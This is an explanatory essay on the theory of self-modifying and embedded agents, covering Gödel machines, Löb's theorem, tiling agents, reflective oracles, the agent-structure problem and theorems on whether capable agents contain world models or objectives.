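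The Bellman equation avoids this problem by assuming that the agent will always choose the best action later. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) point out that AIXI makes the same assumption. An agent that can rewrite itself can't assume this, because its later self might be a different program. It has to treat that program as part of the world and predict what it will do.

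Writing such an objective down is not the difficult part. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, study agents that follow the rule

π*(o) = argmax over actions a of E[ u | π*(o) = a ]

Here o is the agent's observation, u is its utility, and π* is its own policy, which appears on both sides. The agent considers what its utility would be, on average, if it responded to o with a. The definition is circular, but it makes sense because a program can contain a complete description of its own text (programmers call this a quine). The agent will find it harder to prove or predict anything about this policy than to describe it.

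### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) gives the clearest example of a stated objective. A Gödel machine is a program with two parts. One interacts with the environment and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs that some rewrite of the program would improve it. A rewrite can change any of the software, including the proof searcher.

The proofs start from axioms stored in the program:

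- hardware axioms, which describe how each instruction changes the machine's memory
- initial state axioms, which describe the code the machine started with
- reward axioms, which give the costs of computing and acting and identify which inputs count as rewards
- environment axioms, which cover whatever the designer knows about how the world reacts
- the usual axioms of arithmetic and probability
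- utility axioms, which give the overall goal

Schmidhuber's typical utility axiom is

u(s, Env) = E_μ[ Σ from τ = now to T of r(τ) | s, Env ]

where s is the state of the machine, Env is the state of the environment, r(τ) is the reward at time τ, and T is the end of the machine's life. The expectation uses a probability distribution μ, which the machine may know only to be one of a certain set. The formula has no discount factor, but Schmidhuber allows any utility function that a designer can formalise, so each reward could be multiplied by a power of γ.

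The machine maximises expected utility because of the rule in its initial code for accepting rewrites, not because any of these axioms is an instruction to do so. The axioms describe that code, so the machine can reason about the rule as well as follow it.

The rule works as follows. The searcher produces a candidate program together with a proof. A single bit in memory, the switchbit, determines whether the candidate takes over. The machine makes the switch only if it has proved a "target theorem" of the form

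u(state at time t_1 with switchbit = 1) > u(state at time t_1 with switchbit = 0)

The theorem has to refer to a particular time, t_1, because checking a proof takes time. Before switching, the machine makes sure that t_1 has not passed.

The right-hand side is the value of continuing to search, which includes any better rewrite the searcher might find later. Suppose the machine discounts by γ = 0.9 and earns 1 per step. Rewrite X would raise this to 2 but delete the proof searcher. If the machine keeps searching, it will find rewrite Y in five steps and earn 3 per step from then on. Adopting X is worth 20. Continuing to search is worth 21.81 (4.10 from the first five steps and 17.71 from the rest), so the target theorem for X is false. If X left the searcher in place and Y still arrived after five steps, adopting X would be worth 25.90, and the machine could adopt it if it found a proof.

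Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem generalises this. If the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine makes has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. The machine needn't calculate either utility exactly. Schmidhuber suggests that it might easily prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the brief time it takes to install the change.

The guarantee covers only rewrites that the machine makes, and the machine may never make any, because some improvements have no proof and others have proofs too long for it to find. Schmidhuber replies that humans can't do much either when a rewrite's usefulness has no proof, but engineers often adopt unproven improvements after testing them. The guarantee also applies only to utility as the axioms define it, so a machine with a carelessly written goal would become better at pursuing that goal as written.

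On a mailing list in 2004, Yudkowsky objected that the hardest step was missing. Proving that a faster method will pick exactly the same chess moves as a slower one is ordinary mathematics. Justifying a shortcut that works most of the time is harder, because the machine has to prove that the shortcut is probably worth using, given everything that might follow from its mistakes. It is harder still to prove the expected utility of a theorem prover that rewrites programs, including itself. Yudkowsky knew of no formal system that could do this and thought the problem was unsolved. Schmidhuber's paper includes the standard axioms of probability, which let a machine state such claims, but doesn't show that useful proofs of them exist.

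### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem, published by the logician Martin Löb in 1955, also limits what a machine can prove about its own proofs. For any sentence P, a consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic can prove "if P is provable in this theory, then P is true" only if it can prove P.

The argument uses a sentence S that is equivalent to "if S is provable, then P". Suppose the theory proves "if P is provable, then P".

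1. If S is provable, the theory can also prove that S is provable, because checking a proof is a mechanical task. S and this fact together imply P, so P is provable too.
2. By the starting assumption, P then holds.
3. So if S is provable, then P. But that is what S amounts to, so the theory has just proved S.
4. S is therefore provable, and P follows.

Let P be the claim that job A is worth at least as much as job B, and suppose A is worth 10 and B is worth 10.8, so P is false. An agent might adopt the modest principle that if it can prove P, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, it could then prove P. Since it can also prove that 10 is less than 10.8, its theory would be inconsistent and would therefore prove every statement. Gödel's result that no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency is the special case in which P is 0 = 1.

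The agent can still compare the jobs by arithmetic, but it can't prove, within its theory, the general claim that whatever the theory proves is true. A version of the theorem also holds when proof length is limited, so finite memory doesn't by itself exempt an agent from this restriction.

### Trusting a successor

An agent needs that assurance when it builds a successor. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent with a default action and an untrusted component that suggests alternatives. The agent accepts a suggestion only if it comes with a proof, in some theory T, that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's. Anyone who believes T's theorems can conclude that the agent never chooses an action with lower expected utility than the default.

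Now suppose the agent considers switching to a faster successor with the same design. It would like to argue, as before, that the successor will either take its default action or have a proof that another action is at least as good. But to conclude from such a proof that the other action is at least as good, the agent has to assume that what T proves is true, which Löb's theorem prevents if the agent reasons in T.

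Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this "Löbian obstacle" in 2013 in their work on tiling agents, which approve of successors built on the same principles, so that the design repeats over time like tiles across a floor. The agent could avoid the obstacle by checking every action of its successor in advance, but it would then gain little from the successor's ability to work out things it couldn't.

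Fallenstein and Soares argue that Gödel machines face the same obstacle. A Gödel machine can't show that a successor with the same axioms is safe, because it can't rule out that the axioms are inconsistent. It also can't prove that a rewrite is better than continuing unchanged, because if the axioms were inconsistent, the unchanged machine might prove anything and might by luck adopt the best possible program.

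That argument seems to have exceptions. Schmidhuber imagines an environment where the machine gets the maximum reward by repeatedly pressing a lever, but its initial program would first go through a long set-up phase without reward. No program can beat one that starts pressing now. The machine can therefore prove that switching to that program is worthwhile without trusting any of its later proofs, although most useful rewrites are not so obviously unbeatable.

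The simplest way around the obstacle is for each successor to use a weaker theory than its predecessor. Let T_0 be a standard theory, let T_1 be T_0 plus the assumption that T_0's theorems are true, and so on. An agent that uses T_7 can trust a successor that uses T_6, but after seven rewrites its descendant uses T_0, and the sequence has no weaker theory for the next successor to use.

### The procrastination paradox

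An agent that trusts its successors too easily can go wrong in a different way, by putting off an action forever. The agent in the earlier example wants someone to press a button, no matter when. At each step, it can press the button or leave everything as it is, including its own code. In Fallenstein and Soares's account, the agent reasons that if it doesn't press now, then at the next step it will either press or have found an argument that the button will still get pressed later. It concludes that the button gets pressed either way, so it doesn't need to press now. It reasons the same way at every step and never presses the button.

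An agent that uses a standard theory such as ZFC, the usual basis for mathematics, presses the button at once, because it can't prove that its later arguments will be correct. The obstacle to harmless rewrites therefore also prevents this mistake, and a solution to either problem must avoid bringing back the other. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had also found an infinite sequence of theories, each proving that the next one's theorems are true. Fallenstein concludes in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, a technical note from a 2013 workshop, that these theories are consistent but prove some false statements.

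Discounting removes the reason to wait. Suppose pressing the button gives a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9. Pressing now is worth 1, while waiting is worth at most 0.9, because no position at the next step is worth more than 1. So the agent should press now, however much it trusts its later self. As before, discounting is enough only if the rewards are bounded, because a reward that grew by a factor of 1/0.9 at every step would cancel the discount and bring the paradox back.

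Discounting also makes trust between theories easier. Fallenstein and Soares show that, when the rewards and discounts are computable and bounded, a comparison of two discounted sums is equivalent to an infinite list of finite checks. Suppose an agent claims that job A is worth at least as much as job B, and no job can pay more than 12 at any step. The first 47 steps of job A are worth 9.93, and all later steps could add at most 0.85. The total of 10.78 is less than job B's 10.8, so the claim fails after 47 steps. Any false claim of this kind fails some finite check. A consistent theory can't prove such a claim, because it could also prove that the check fails, which would be a contradiction. A consistent theory can, however, prove the false claim that someone will eventually press a button, because no finite number of steps without a press refutes it.

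So an agent with a discounted objective needs its successor's theory to be consistent, but not necessarily right about everything. Fallenstein and Soares use the sequence of true theories from the 2013 workshop, in which T_n trusts T_(n+1) about claims that infinitely many finite checks all succeed. Because the index rises with each rewrite instead of falling, the agent can keep rewriting itself forever, but it can't use the same theory throughout.

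*Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) explains that a program can list an endless sequence of consistent theories in which each proves the next one's consistency. The same is possible for 1-consistency, a stronger property that also guarantees the theories are right about claims such as "every order is followed by a delivery". No program can list such a sequence for 2-consistency, which covers claims such as "from some day on, the robot never breaks down again". Łełyk and Walsh show that some sequences do exist for 2-consistency if their definitions are more complicated than a program's output can be. An agent whose rewrites all follow from its program therefore can't pass on trust in 2-consistency for ever. The discounted objective needs only the weakest kind of trust, trust in consistency, which is an advantage over goals about the long run.

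Some readers doubt that the paradox matters. In the discussion of *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, one commenter remarks that it arises only if the chain of agents never ends, because a last agent would have nobody to leave the button to and so would press it. Another finds infinite decision problems too unlikely to worry about. The usual reply is that people see at once that somebody has to press the button, so a theory of reasoning that doesn't account for this is incomplete. Discounting solves the paradox, but a participant asks whether a wonderful civilisation that lasts for a finite time could ever be almost as good as one that lasts for ever. Anyone who thinks it couldn't has a reason to reject discounting.

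### Trust without proof

Löb's theorem concerns proof, and Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that it doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. Demski and colleagues build on this with theorems about agents that maximise expected utility. Their agents use the circular rule for π* and calculate expectations from the beliefs they had before making any observation, an approach called updateless decision theory.

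A bet shows why the earlier beliefs matter. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, an agent that would pay expects to gain (100 − 10)/2 = $45. Once the coin has landed heads, an ordinary agent refuses, because paying would only lose it $10. Knowing this before the toss, it would want to rewrite itself into an agent that pays. The updateless agent already pays, so it has no reason to rewrite itself.

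Updateless agents can still fail to coordinate with themselves. Suppose an agent chooses between a red and a green button, forgets its choice, and chooses again. It gets $10 for choosing green twice, $5 for choosing red twice and nothing for choosing one of each. If it thinks its other choice is red with probability q, red is worth 5q and green is worth 10(1 − q), so it will choose red whenever q is above 2/3. Such an agent would benefit from being rewritten to choose green both times.

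The main theorem in *Understanding Trust* assumes that problems like this don't arise and that each self-modification can change only one of the agent's responses. Under these and a few other conditions, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. It has to know that its later choices will come from the same rule, but not what those choices will be.

One very demanding condition is that the agent must expect its later choice to be at least as good as the best option, even if it doesn't yet know which option that is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. Suppose an agent gives an 80% chance to its rule choosing job B and a 20% chance to its rule choosing job A. It expects 0.8 × 10.8 + 0.2 × 10 = 10.64 from its later choice, which is 0.16 less than it would get by rewriting itself to take B. *Tiling Without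 Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of research notes, relaxes the condition to allow shortfalls up to some limit, such as 0.16, and finds that the agent never expects to gain more than that limit by modifying itself. For the incentive to disappear, the shortfall must shrink to zero as the agent learns, for every choice that the agent could modify.

These theorems also assume that an agent can have coherent probabilities about what its own probabilities will lead it to do. Demski and colleagues count this as another weakness, since ordinary probability theory doesn't show how to get such probabilities.

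### Consistent predictions of one's own choices

A program can request a prediction of its own output, either 0 or 1, and then output the opposite, so no definite prediction can be right. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult for answers it may be unable to compute. A reflective oracle, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015, handles such programs by sometimes answering at random.

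*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) defines a reflective oracle by how it answers queries. A query consists of a program, a history and a number p, and the program can consult the same oracle. If the program always produces an output, let q be the probability that this output is 1, given the history. The oracle answers yes if p is below q and no if p is above q. If p equals q, it may answer at random with any probability. If the program sometimes runs for ever, the oracle in effect divides the missing probability between 0 and 1.

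Suppose the contrary program queries the oracle on whether its own probability q of outputting 1 is above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the oracle returns yes and 1 if it returns no. If q were above 1/2, the oracle would return yes and the program would always output 0, so q would be 0. If q were below 1/2, the program would always output 1, so q would be 1. The only consistent value is q = 1/2, where the oracle can return yes half the time.

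The same method gives a definite value to an objective that depends on a prediction of the agent. Suppose job B's employer predicts the probability p that the agent will take job B, and pays the 12 with probability 1 − p. Job B is then worth 10.8(1 − p). If the agent were certain to take B, B would be worth nothing and the agent would prefer A, which is worth 10. If it were certain to take A, B would be worth 10.8 and the agent would prefer B. The only consistent prediction is p ≈ 0.074, which makes both jobs worth 10. The agent is then indifferent between them, so it can take B with that probability.

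Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, use reflective oracles to solve a long-standing problem about agents that predict one another. Each agent needs a set of hypotheses that includes the other agents' strategies, but its own best strategy depends on that set. Adding missing strategies to the sets changes which strategies are best, so the sets then lack the new best strategies. With a reflective oracle, Wyeth and colleagues construct a set that contains every computable strategy as well as the best responses to beliefs over the set. They also use the oracle to build an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy, which answers a question left open by work on Self-AIXI.

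Reflective oracles are closer to real computers than they sound, because some are limit computable, as AIXI's near-optimal choices are. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a version of AIXI with such an oracle as an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach, because the agent can act on its best approximation so far. The approach is still far from practical.

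Kusum's own results concern prediction when a model covers only part of what happens. Suppose every even-numbered bit in a sequence repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable rule. The standard universal predictor, which AIXI's predictions are based on, can fail to learn this pattern. Kusum proves that a predictor with a reflective oracle learns it. An agent's knowledge of itself is likely to be partial in a similar way.

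A consistent prediction can still be false. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* considers an endless line of agents, each of which has to press a button unless it is certain that a later agent will. If the oracle gave a probability below 1 that any agent from some point on would press the button, the agent at that point would have to press it, making the probability 1. So the oracle must always predict that the button will be pressed. But then no agent has to press it, and the prediction is consistent even if none ever does. The post mentions a suggestion to allow only continuous utility functions, such as a discounted sum of bounded rewards.

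### Agents that belong to the world they predict

Most agents have a model of the world and a separate procedure for choosing actions. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, remove this division. Their agents have beliefs about "universes", each of which describes the environment and the agent together. Such an agent predicts its next action the same way it predicts its next observation, and it uses both actions and observations as evidence to update its beliefs about everything else.

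To choose an action, the agent ignores its prediction of what it will do and uses its predictions of what would follow each action to maximise the expected discounted sum of rewards. This works only if the agent gives every available action a probability above zero. If it were certain that it would take job B, the probability of any result given that it took job A would be zero divided by zero, so it couldn't compare the jobs.

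This approach also reveals an ambiguity in the word "expected". Suppose an agent plays a game against a copy of itself. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. On the evidential reading, the agent treats its own choice as evidence about its copy's choice, so it compares 3 with 1 and cooperates. On the causal reading, it considers only what its choice causes, so it treats the copy's choice as fixed, and defecting is better whatever the copy does. If the agent is less sure that the other player is similar, and thinks they will make the same choice with probability s, the evidential reading favours cooperating when 3s > s + 5(1 − s), or s is above about 0.71. Meulemans and colleagues adopt the evidential reading, partly because current AI models also learn what tends to follow an action, not what the action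 causes. But the formula E[Σ γ^t r_t] doesn't specify which reading to use, so a complete statement of the objective has to include it.

The agent's hypotheses must also include a universe that contains the agent itself and any similar agents. Meulemans and colleagues show that reflective oracles can provide this, and prove that an alternative exists, a universal predictor whose hypotheses include programs that use the same predictor. If the true universe is among an agent's hypotheses, the agent's predictions converge to the truth, including those about its own actions. This theorem applies to idealised agents and doesn't establish how much experience a real agent would need.

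### Learning to predict one's own values

Hibbard (2015), in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, takes a more practical route. Agents with limited resources should be able to foresee that more resources would help them, but they can't simulate what they would compute with resources they don't have. Hibbard's agent therefore learns from its record. At each step t, it looks back at every earlier step i and calculates

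value of step i = [ Σ from j = i to t of γ^(j−i) u(h_j) ] / (1 − γ^(t−i+1))

where u(h_j) is the utility of the history up to step j. The top line is the discounted sum of what has happened since step i. The bottom line scales it up to allow for what hasn't happened yet. The agent adds these values to its observations and learns a model that predicts them. It then takes the action with the highest predicted value, without looking any further ahead.

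For example, after three steps in job A the sum is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, and dividing by 1 − 0.729 gives exactly 10. The scaling works less well for job B, because it treats a single payment as if similar payments would follow. B's scaled value is 56.8 after two steps, 16.6 after ten and 10.86 after fifty, approaching the true value of 10.8. If B paid 11 instead of 12, its true value would be 9.9, but its scaled value would be higher than A's for the first 43 steps. An agent that acted on short records would favour early payments more than its objective does.

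In this design, the utility function and γ apply only to the past, and a learned model deals with the future. Hibbard says the model isn't circular, because an agent with limited history and resources will learn only an approximate model of itself. Since the agent makes no assumption about its later form, the model can include the effects of the agent's improvements to itself. Hibbard's example is chess, where search depth and playing strength have a roughly regular relationship, so one can predict an improved program's strength before building it.

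The agent can't prove that such predictions are right. Hibbard thinks that practical systems will depend on statistical learning, and that assurances about their safety may have to be confidence levels instead of proofs. This avoids Löb's theorem, but the confidence is only as reliable as the evidence, and a record of small improvements may be a poor guide to a rewrite unlike anything the agent has tried.

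Programs that edit their own code already rely on evidence of this kind. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues, examines coding agents that modify themselves and favour the versions that score best on programming benchmarks. It reports that a version's score doesn't match its potential for producing better versions later. This mismatch can mislead an agent choosing between rewrites X and Y. A benchmark would rate a program with X above the original, because the program with X earns 2 per step instead of 1, even though the original is five steps away from finding Y and is worth more.

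## Whether competent behaviour requires an internal objective

Sondik's machine acts optimally without containing an objective, but it solves only one small problem. An agent that does well in many different situations might need more inside it, perhaps including a goal that it stores and consults. Researchers have tried to prove something like this, and they now have good theorems about models of the world but none yet about objectives.

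### The lookup table and its history

In 2019 Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory of agents, asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. He meant an architecture with something like a model of the world, a goal, and a search for outputs that the model predicts will achieve the goal. The question is usually called the agent-structure problem, after LessWrong's *Agent-Structure Problem*.

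An agent could behave competently without an internal objective by following a lookup table that lists an action for every sequence of observations it could receive. Over a fixed period, such a table can copy any deterministic agent without containing a model, a goal or a search. But with two possible observations at each step, the table needs 262,142 rows for 17 steps and about 2.5 × 10^30 for 100 steps.

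Garrabrant replied that producing such a table might require an agent-like search somewhere else. He conjectured that agent-like behaviour requires agent-like architecture in the program, in its causal history, or in the process that brought the program to our attention. The last possibility covers a program that prints every possible table, because somebody then has to search for a good one.

That is plausible, but it doesn't settle whether the agent itself now contains a goal. Sondik's machine need not contain one, yet it fits the conjecture because Sondik worked out its rule in advance. A wasp that always repeats the same routine need not contain one either, and it also fits if evolution counts as a search.

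### An attempt to state the problem exactly

Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, describes how a small research team tried to state the question mathematically. The team's working hypothesis was that an agent has three parts: a world model, a planning module and a representation of its values.

One thought experiment is to run every policy in a large class of environments and discard those that fall too far short of ideal performance. Policies whose descriptions are too long are also discarded, which removes giant lookup tables. The length limit must leave room for at least one real agent, or no good policy would remain. The environments must also be varied. If they were all mazes without loops, the rule "stay against the left wall" would solve every one.

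The team hoped to find a formula for the least agent structure that a surviving policy could have, given its length, running time and performance. On their scale, a lookup table scores 0 and an ideal agent scores 1. Ideally, the minimum would approach 1 as the tests became longer and stricter. Altair says they have no theorem or even a conjecture, because they haven't defined agent structure or most of the other terms. He would find a disproof as exciting as a proof.

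Limiting the length of a program may not be enough to ensure that it contains an objective. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 has to choose between a steady wage and a single payment at the next step, each a whole number from 1 to 1,000. A table listing the best choice for every pair would need a million rows. A circuit that multiplies the wage by 10 and the payment by 0.9, then compares the results, makes the same choices and is much shorter, but it doesn't contain a statement of its goal either.

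### The good regulator theorem

An older theorem seems to show that successful control requires a model. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) describes a regulator that sees the state of a system and chooses a response. The state and the response together determine an output, and the regulator's task is to minimise the output's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable it is.

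For example, suppose that a room is 10 degrees on cold days and 20 on mild days, that cold and mild days are equally common, and that a heater adds 10 degrees. Turning the heater on only on cold days keeps the room at 20, so the entropy of its temperature is zero. Leaving the heater on every day makes the room 20 or 30 with equal probability, so the entropy is one bit.

Conant and Ashby's theorem is that if a regulator achieves the lowest possible entropy and doesn't randomise unnecessarily, its response is a fixed function of the system's state. They interpreted this function as a model of the system. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object in *General agents contain world models* that the function could be constant. If a heating system always brought the room to exactly 25 degrees when left on, leaving it on would be perfect regulation, and this response would count as a model of the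 weather even though it didn't depend on the weather.

Minimising entropy is also a strange goal, because a room that is always at 50 degrees scores as well as one that is always at 20. The original paper is hard to follow, and the mathematician John Baez, quoted in a comment on *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021), got stuck because the original doesn't clearly state its hypotheses and conclusion. Wentworth's essay proves a version of the theorem for a regulator that sees only part of its environment and maximises expected utility.

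Harwood (2025), in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, did the same for entropy and allowed the output to depend randomly on the state and the response. He proved that a good regulator's response is a fixed function of what it observes, and that it responds the same way to any two observations that imply the same probabilities for the system's state. If forecasts of frost and of snow both mean a 90% chance of a cold day, a good regulator treats them alike.

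The proof relies on the fact that the entropy of a mixture of probability distributions is never below the average entropy of its components. If the regulator sometimes takes action 1 and sometimes action 2 after the same observation, the output's distribution is a mixture of the distributions produced by each action. So always taking one of the two actions does at least as well as mixing them, and strictly better unless both actions give the same distribution, in which case mixing is unnecessary. The same reasoning applies to taking different actions after two equivalent forecasts.

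Harwood stresses that these results describe a regulator's behaviour, not its internal structure. A good regulator acts as if it had worked out the probabilities, but internally it could be a short table of responses. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a related result in which the model is an observer's interpretation of the system. One commenter on Harwood's post pointed out that a thermostat regulates a room's temperature without modelling anything. Harwood replied that his theorem is a toy model for studying agents and isn't meant for building thermostats.

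### Recovering a model from an agent with many goals

Richens and colleagues get a much stronger result by requiring the agent to achieve many different goals. They make these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and its probabilities never change.
- The agent sees the state, and it can eventually get from any state to any other.
- The agent's policy is a deterministic function of its history and the goal it has been given.
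- Each goal is a sequence of subgoals in temporal logic, such as reaching the depot eventually and then the door, or a choice between several such sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.
- For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can query the policy can calculate an estimate P̂ that satisfies

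|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

To see how the proof works, suppose a door opens 70% of the time when a robot pushes it. The experimenter offers the robot two goals, each of which requires it to turn and then push the door ten times. It achieves the first if it turns left now and the door opens at most k times, and the second if it turns right now and the door opens more than k times. The robot can always return to the door, so its best chance of achieving either goal depends only on how often the door opens.

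| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

As the experimenter raises k, a perfect robot switches from turning right to turning left at k = 7, which gives an estimate of 7/10 = 0.7. The experimenter only needs to see the robot's first move for each k, and the robot never has to push the door.

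A robot with δ = 0.5 may choose the worse goal if that goal's chance of success is at least half that of the better one. It could therefore switch at 6, 7 or 8, which gives an estimate between 0.6 and 0.8. Ten pushes correspond to a depth of 21, for which the formula allows an error of up to 0.20. With 1,000 pushes, the limit falls to 0.02. So even an agent that often fails must carry accurate information about its environment to meet this standard on very long goals.

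The theorem doesn't extend to agents that pursue only goals for the next step. If every action had the same effects, any policy would be optimal for such goals. A short-sighted policy is therefore compatible with any value of P.

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of their method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. With a depth setting of 50, the average error was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience and 0.034 for agents trained on 10,000. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee didn't apply to them, but the method still worked. The experiment supports the extraction method, but it can't show that an agent designed without a model would develop one, because these agents planned with an explicit learned model.

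In the paper's title, "contain" means that somebody can compute the model from the policy's responses. Richens and colleagues say they haven't shown that the agent uses the model, for example to plan. A table with a row for every history and goal would also satisfy their assumptions, so the theorem doesn't settle Garrabrant's question about architecture.

### Bets that require prediction and memory

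*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise and can't see the whole state. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) also covers such agents and assumes only that they do well on average. Its results are selection theorems, which derive facts about an agent's internals from how well it performs.

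Nayebi's agents bet on whether an event will happen if they take specified actions, such as whether a door will be open after a robot has pushed it twice. An agent's regret is the proportion by which its chance of winning falls short of the best possible chance.

Suppose the event has a probability of 0.8, and the robot bets against it 10% of the time. It wins with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, when it could have won with probability 0.8, so its regret is 0.075. In general,

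regret = w × 4d / (1 + 2d)

where w is the probability of making the worse bet and d is the distance between the event's probability and 1/2. Mistakes about near coin flips cost almost nothing, but mistakes about lopsided bets are expensive.

Now suppose the robot's average regret over all its bets is at most R. Averaging the formula shows that the overall probability of a wrong bet with d at or above some level d₀ is at most

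R(1 + 2d₀) / 4d₀

For d₀ = 0.3, this is R/0.75. If R is 0.03 and half of the bets are at least that lopsided, the robot gets at most 8% of those wrong. Nayebi concludes that the robot must have some internal mechanism that can predict the results of its actions well enough to choose the right side.

When the agent sees the whole state, bets like the choice between at most k and more than k openings let an experimenter estimate each P, as before. With N attempts per bet, the average error is at most

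t/√N + R(1 + 2d₀) / 4d₀ + a term that shrinks like 1/N

where t = √((1 + 2d₀)/(1 − 2d₀)). The proof adds up the agent's wrong choices across all values of k. Only values near the true median give close bets, and there are few of them relative to N. The regret formula limits the mistakes at all the other values. Unlike Richens and colleagues' bound, this one doesn't shrink to zero as the goals get longer, because an agent with low average regret could know nothing about a few doors.

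A similar argument shows that some agents need memory. Suppose a robot is at a closed door. A customer is behind it with probability 0.8 if the robot came from the depot and 0.2 if it came from the charger. The robot sees the same door either way. If its memory is in the same state in both cases, it must bet on a customer with the same probability q. Its regret is then 0.75(1 − q) in one case and 0.75q in the other, which average 0.375 whatever q is. If 20% of the test cases are like this, the robot's average regret is at least 0.075. A robot with lower average regret must remember something about where it came from.

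Simple bets reveal only part of the information the agent must have. A robot that always bets on an event might assign it a probability of 0.6 or 0.9. The experimenter can find out which by offering a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, then varying that chance. With K evenly spaced chances and an average regret of R over these choices, the mean squared error of the estimated probability is at most 2R + 1/(4K²). The choices of an agent with no regret on ten lotteries therefore reveal the probability to within about 0.05.

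Nayebi extends the memory theorem to environments with hidden circumstances, or regimes, that can change which bet is right. A capable agent must track the regime when it matters, and he compares the variables that do this to emotions. But these variables carry information about what will happen, and his proofs would hold even if the agent's only preference were to win whatever bet it was given. He also notes that no such theorem can guarantee that an agent makes distinctions its tasks never test.

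### One goal or many

Neither theorem shows that an agent contains a fixed utility function. In Richens and colleagues' setting, the agent receives its goal from outside, and the environment has no reward function or discount factor. They compare their method with planning, which derives a policy from a model and a goal, and with inverse reinforcement learning, which derives a goal from a policy and a model. Their method derives a model from a policy and a goal, so its user must already know the goal. Nayebi's agents likewise receive each bet from outside.

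The result for a single goal is very different. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, consider an agent that is optimal for one fixed reward function. They assume that an observer initially regards all transition probabilities as equally likely. On learning the optimal policy, the observer gains exactly

(number of states) × log₂(number of actions)

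bits of information about the environment. This holds for any reward function that isn't constant, and for discounted, finite and long-run average totals.

The proof depends on symmetry. If one policy is optimal in an environment, we can make any other policy optimal instead by swapping the effects of the actions on which the two differ. Each policy is therefore optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. Almost every environment has only one optimal policy, so learning which policy is optimal rules out almost all the environments outside that policy's share.

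For 20 states and 5 actions, the formula gives about 46 bits, just enough to write down one action for each state. The environment has 1,900 independent transition probabilities, which would take 19,000 bits to store at 10 bits each. An agent with one fixed goal can therefore be optimal while carrying very little information about the world.

The same symmetry means that every reward function and every γ make each policy optimal equally often. An observer who knows nothing about the environment therefore learns nothing about the agent's goal or discount factor from its policy, though Harwood and colleagues don't draw this conclusion in their main argument.

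These results suggest that an agent that serves many goals needs a variable for its current goal, while an agent with one unchanging goal can have that goal compiled into its policy. This is an inference that none of the papers proves.

Suppose the charger is to the left of a junction and the customers are to the right. If a robot sometimes has to charge and sometimes has to deliver, what it sees or what it remembers must differ between the two cases for it to turn the correct way each time. If its instructions are still on a screen when it reaches the junction, it can read them again. If the screen goes blank before then, the robot has to remember the goal, for the same reason that it had to remember where it came from. But a robot that only ever delivers can just follow the rule "turn right".

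Saving storage is another reason to have such a variable. In the environment with 20 states, separate tables for 1,000 unrelated goals would take about 46,000 bits, much more than the 19,000 for a model. An agent could save space by storing the model once, along with a general planner and a description of the current goal. For a single goal, a table takes far less space than the model.

But an agent needs to store as data only the parts of its objective that change from one task to the next. If a robot receives a different reward function each day but always uses γ = 0.9 and always maximises an expected sum, it needs to hold the reward function as data. The other four parts of the objective can stay in its program. If some customers were patient and others impatient, γ would have to be data as well. The argument therefore supports storing parts of the objective much better than it supports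 stating the whole objective. It supports storing a top-level objective least of all, because that goal stays the same while the subgoals change.

An agent with one goal in a changing world is a harder case. If the charger and the customers swap sides, "turn right" becomes the wrong rule, and the robot needs a way to judge a new one. That could be a reward function, learned values, or an engineer who retrains it. A robot that has to work out new rules without help needs its own standard for judging them, but that standard could still be part of its machinery and not something it can read.

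### Language models as lookup tables

*LLMs as Giant Lookup-Tables of Shallow Circuits*, a post from March 2026, argues that language models can be capable without agent-like architecture, though the enormous variety of goals they serve might suggest that they have it. In 2019 its author would have expected systems this capable to pursue their goals ruthlessly, but the models of early 2026 mostly didn't.

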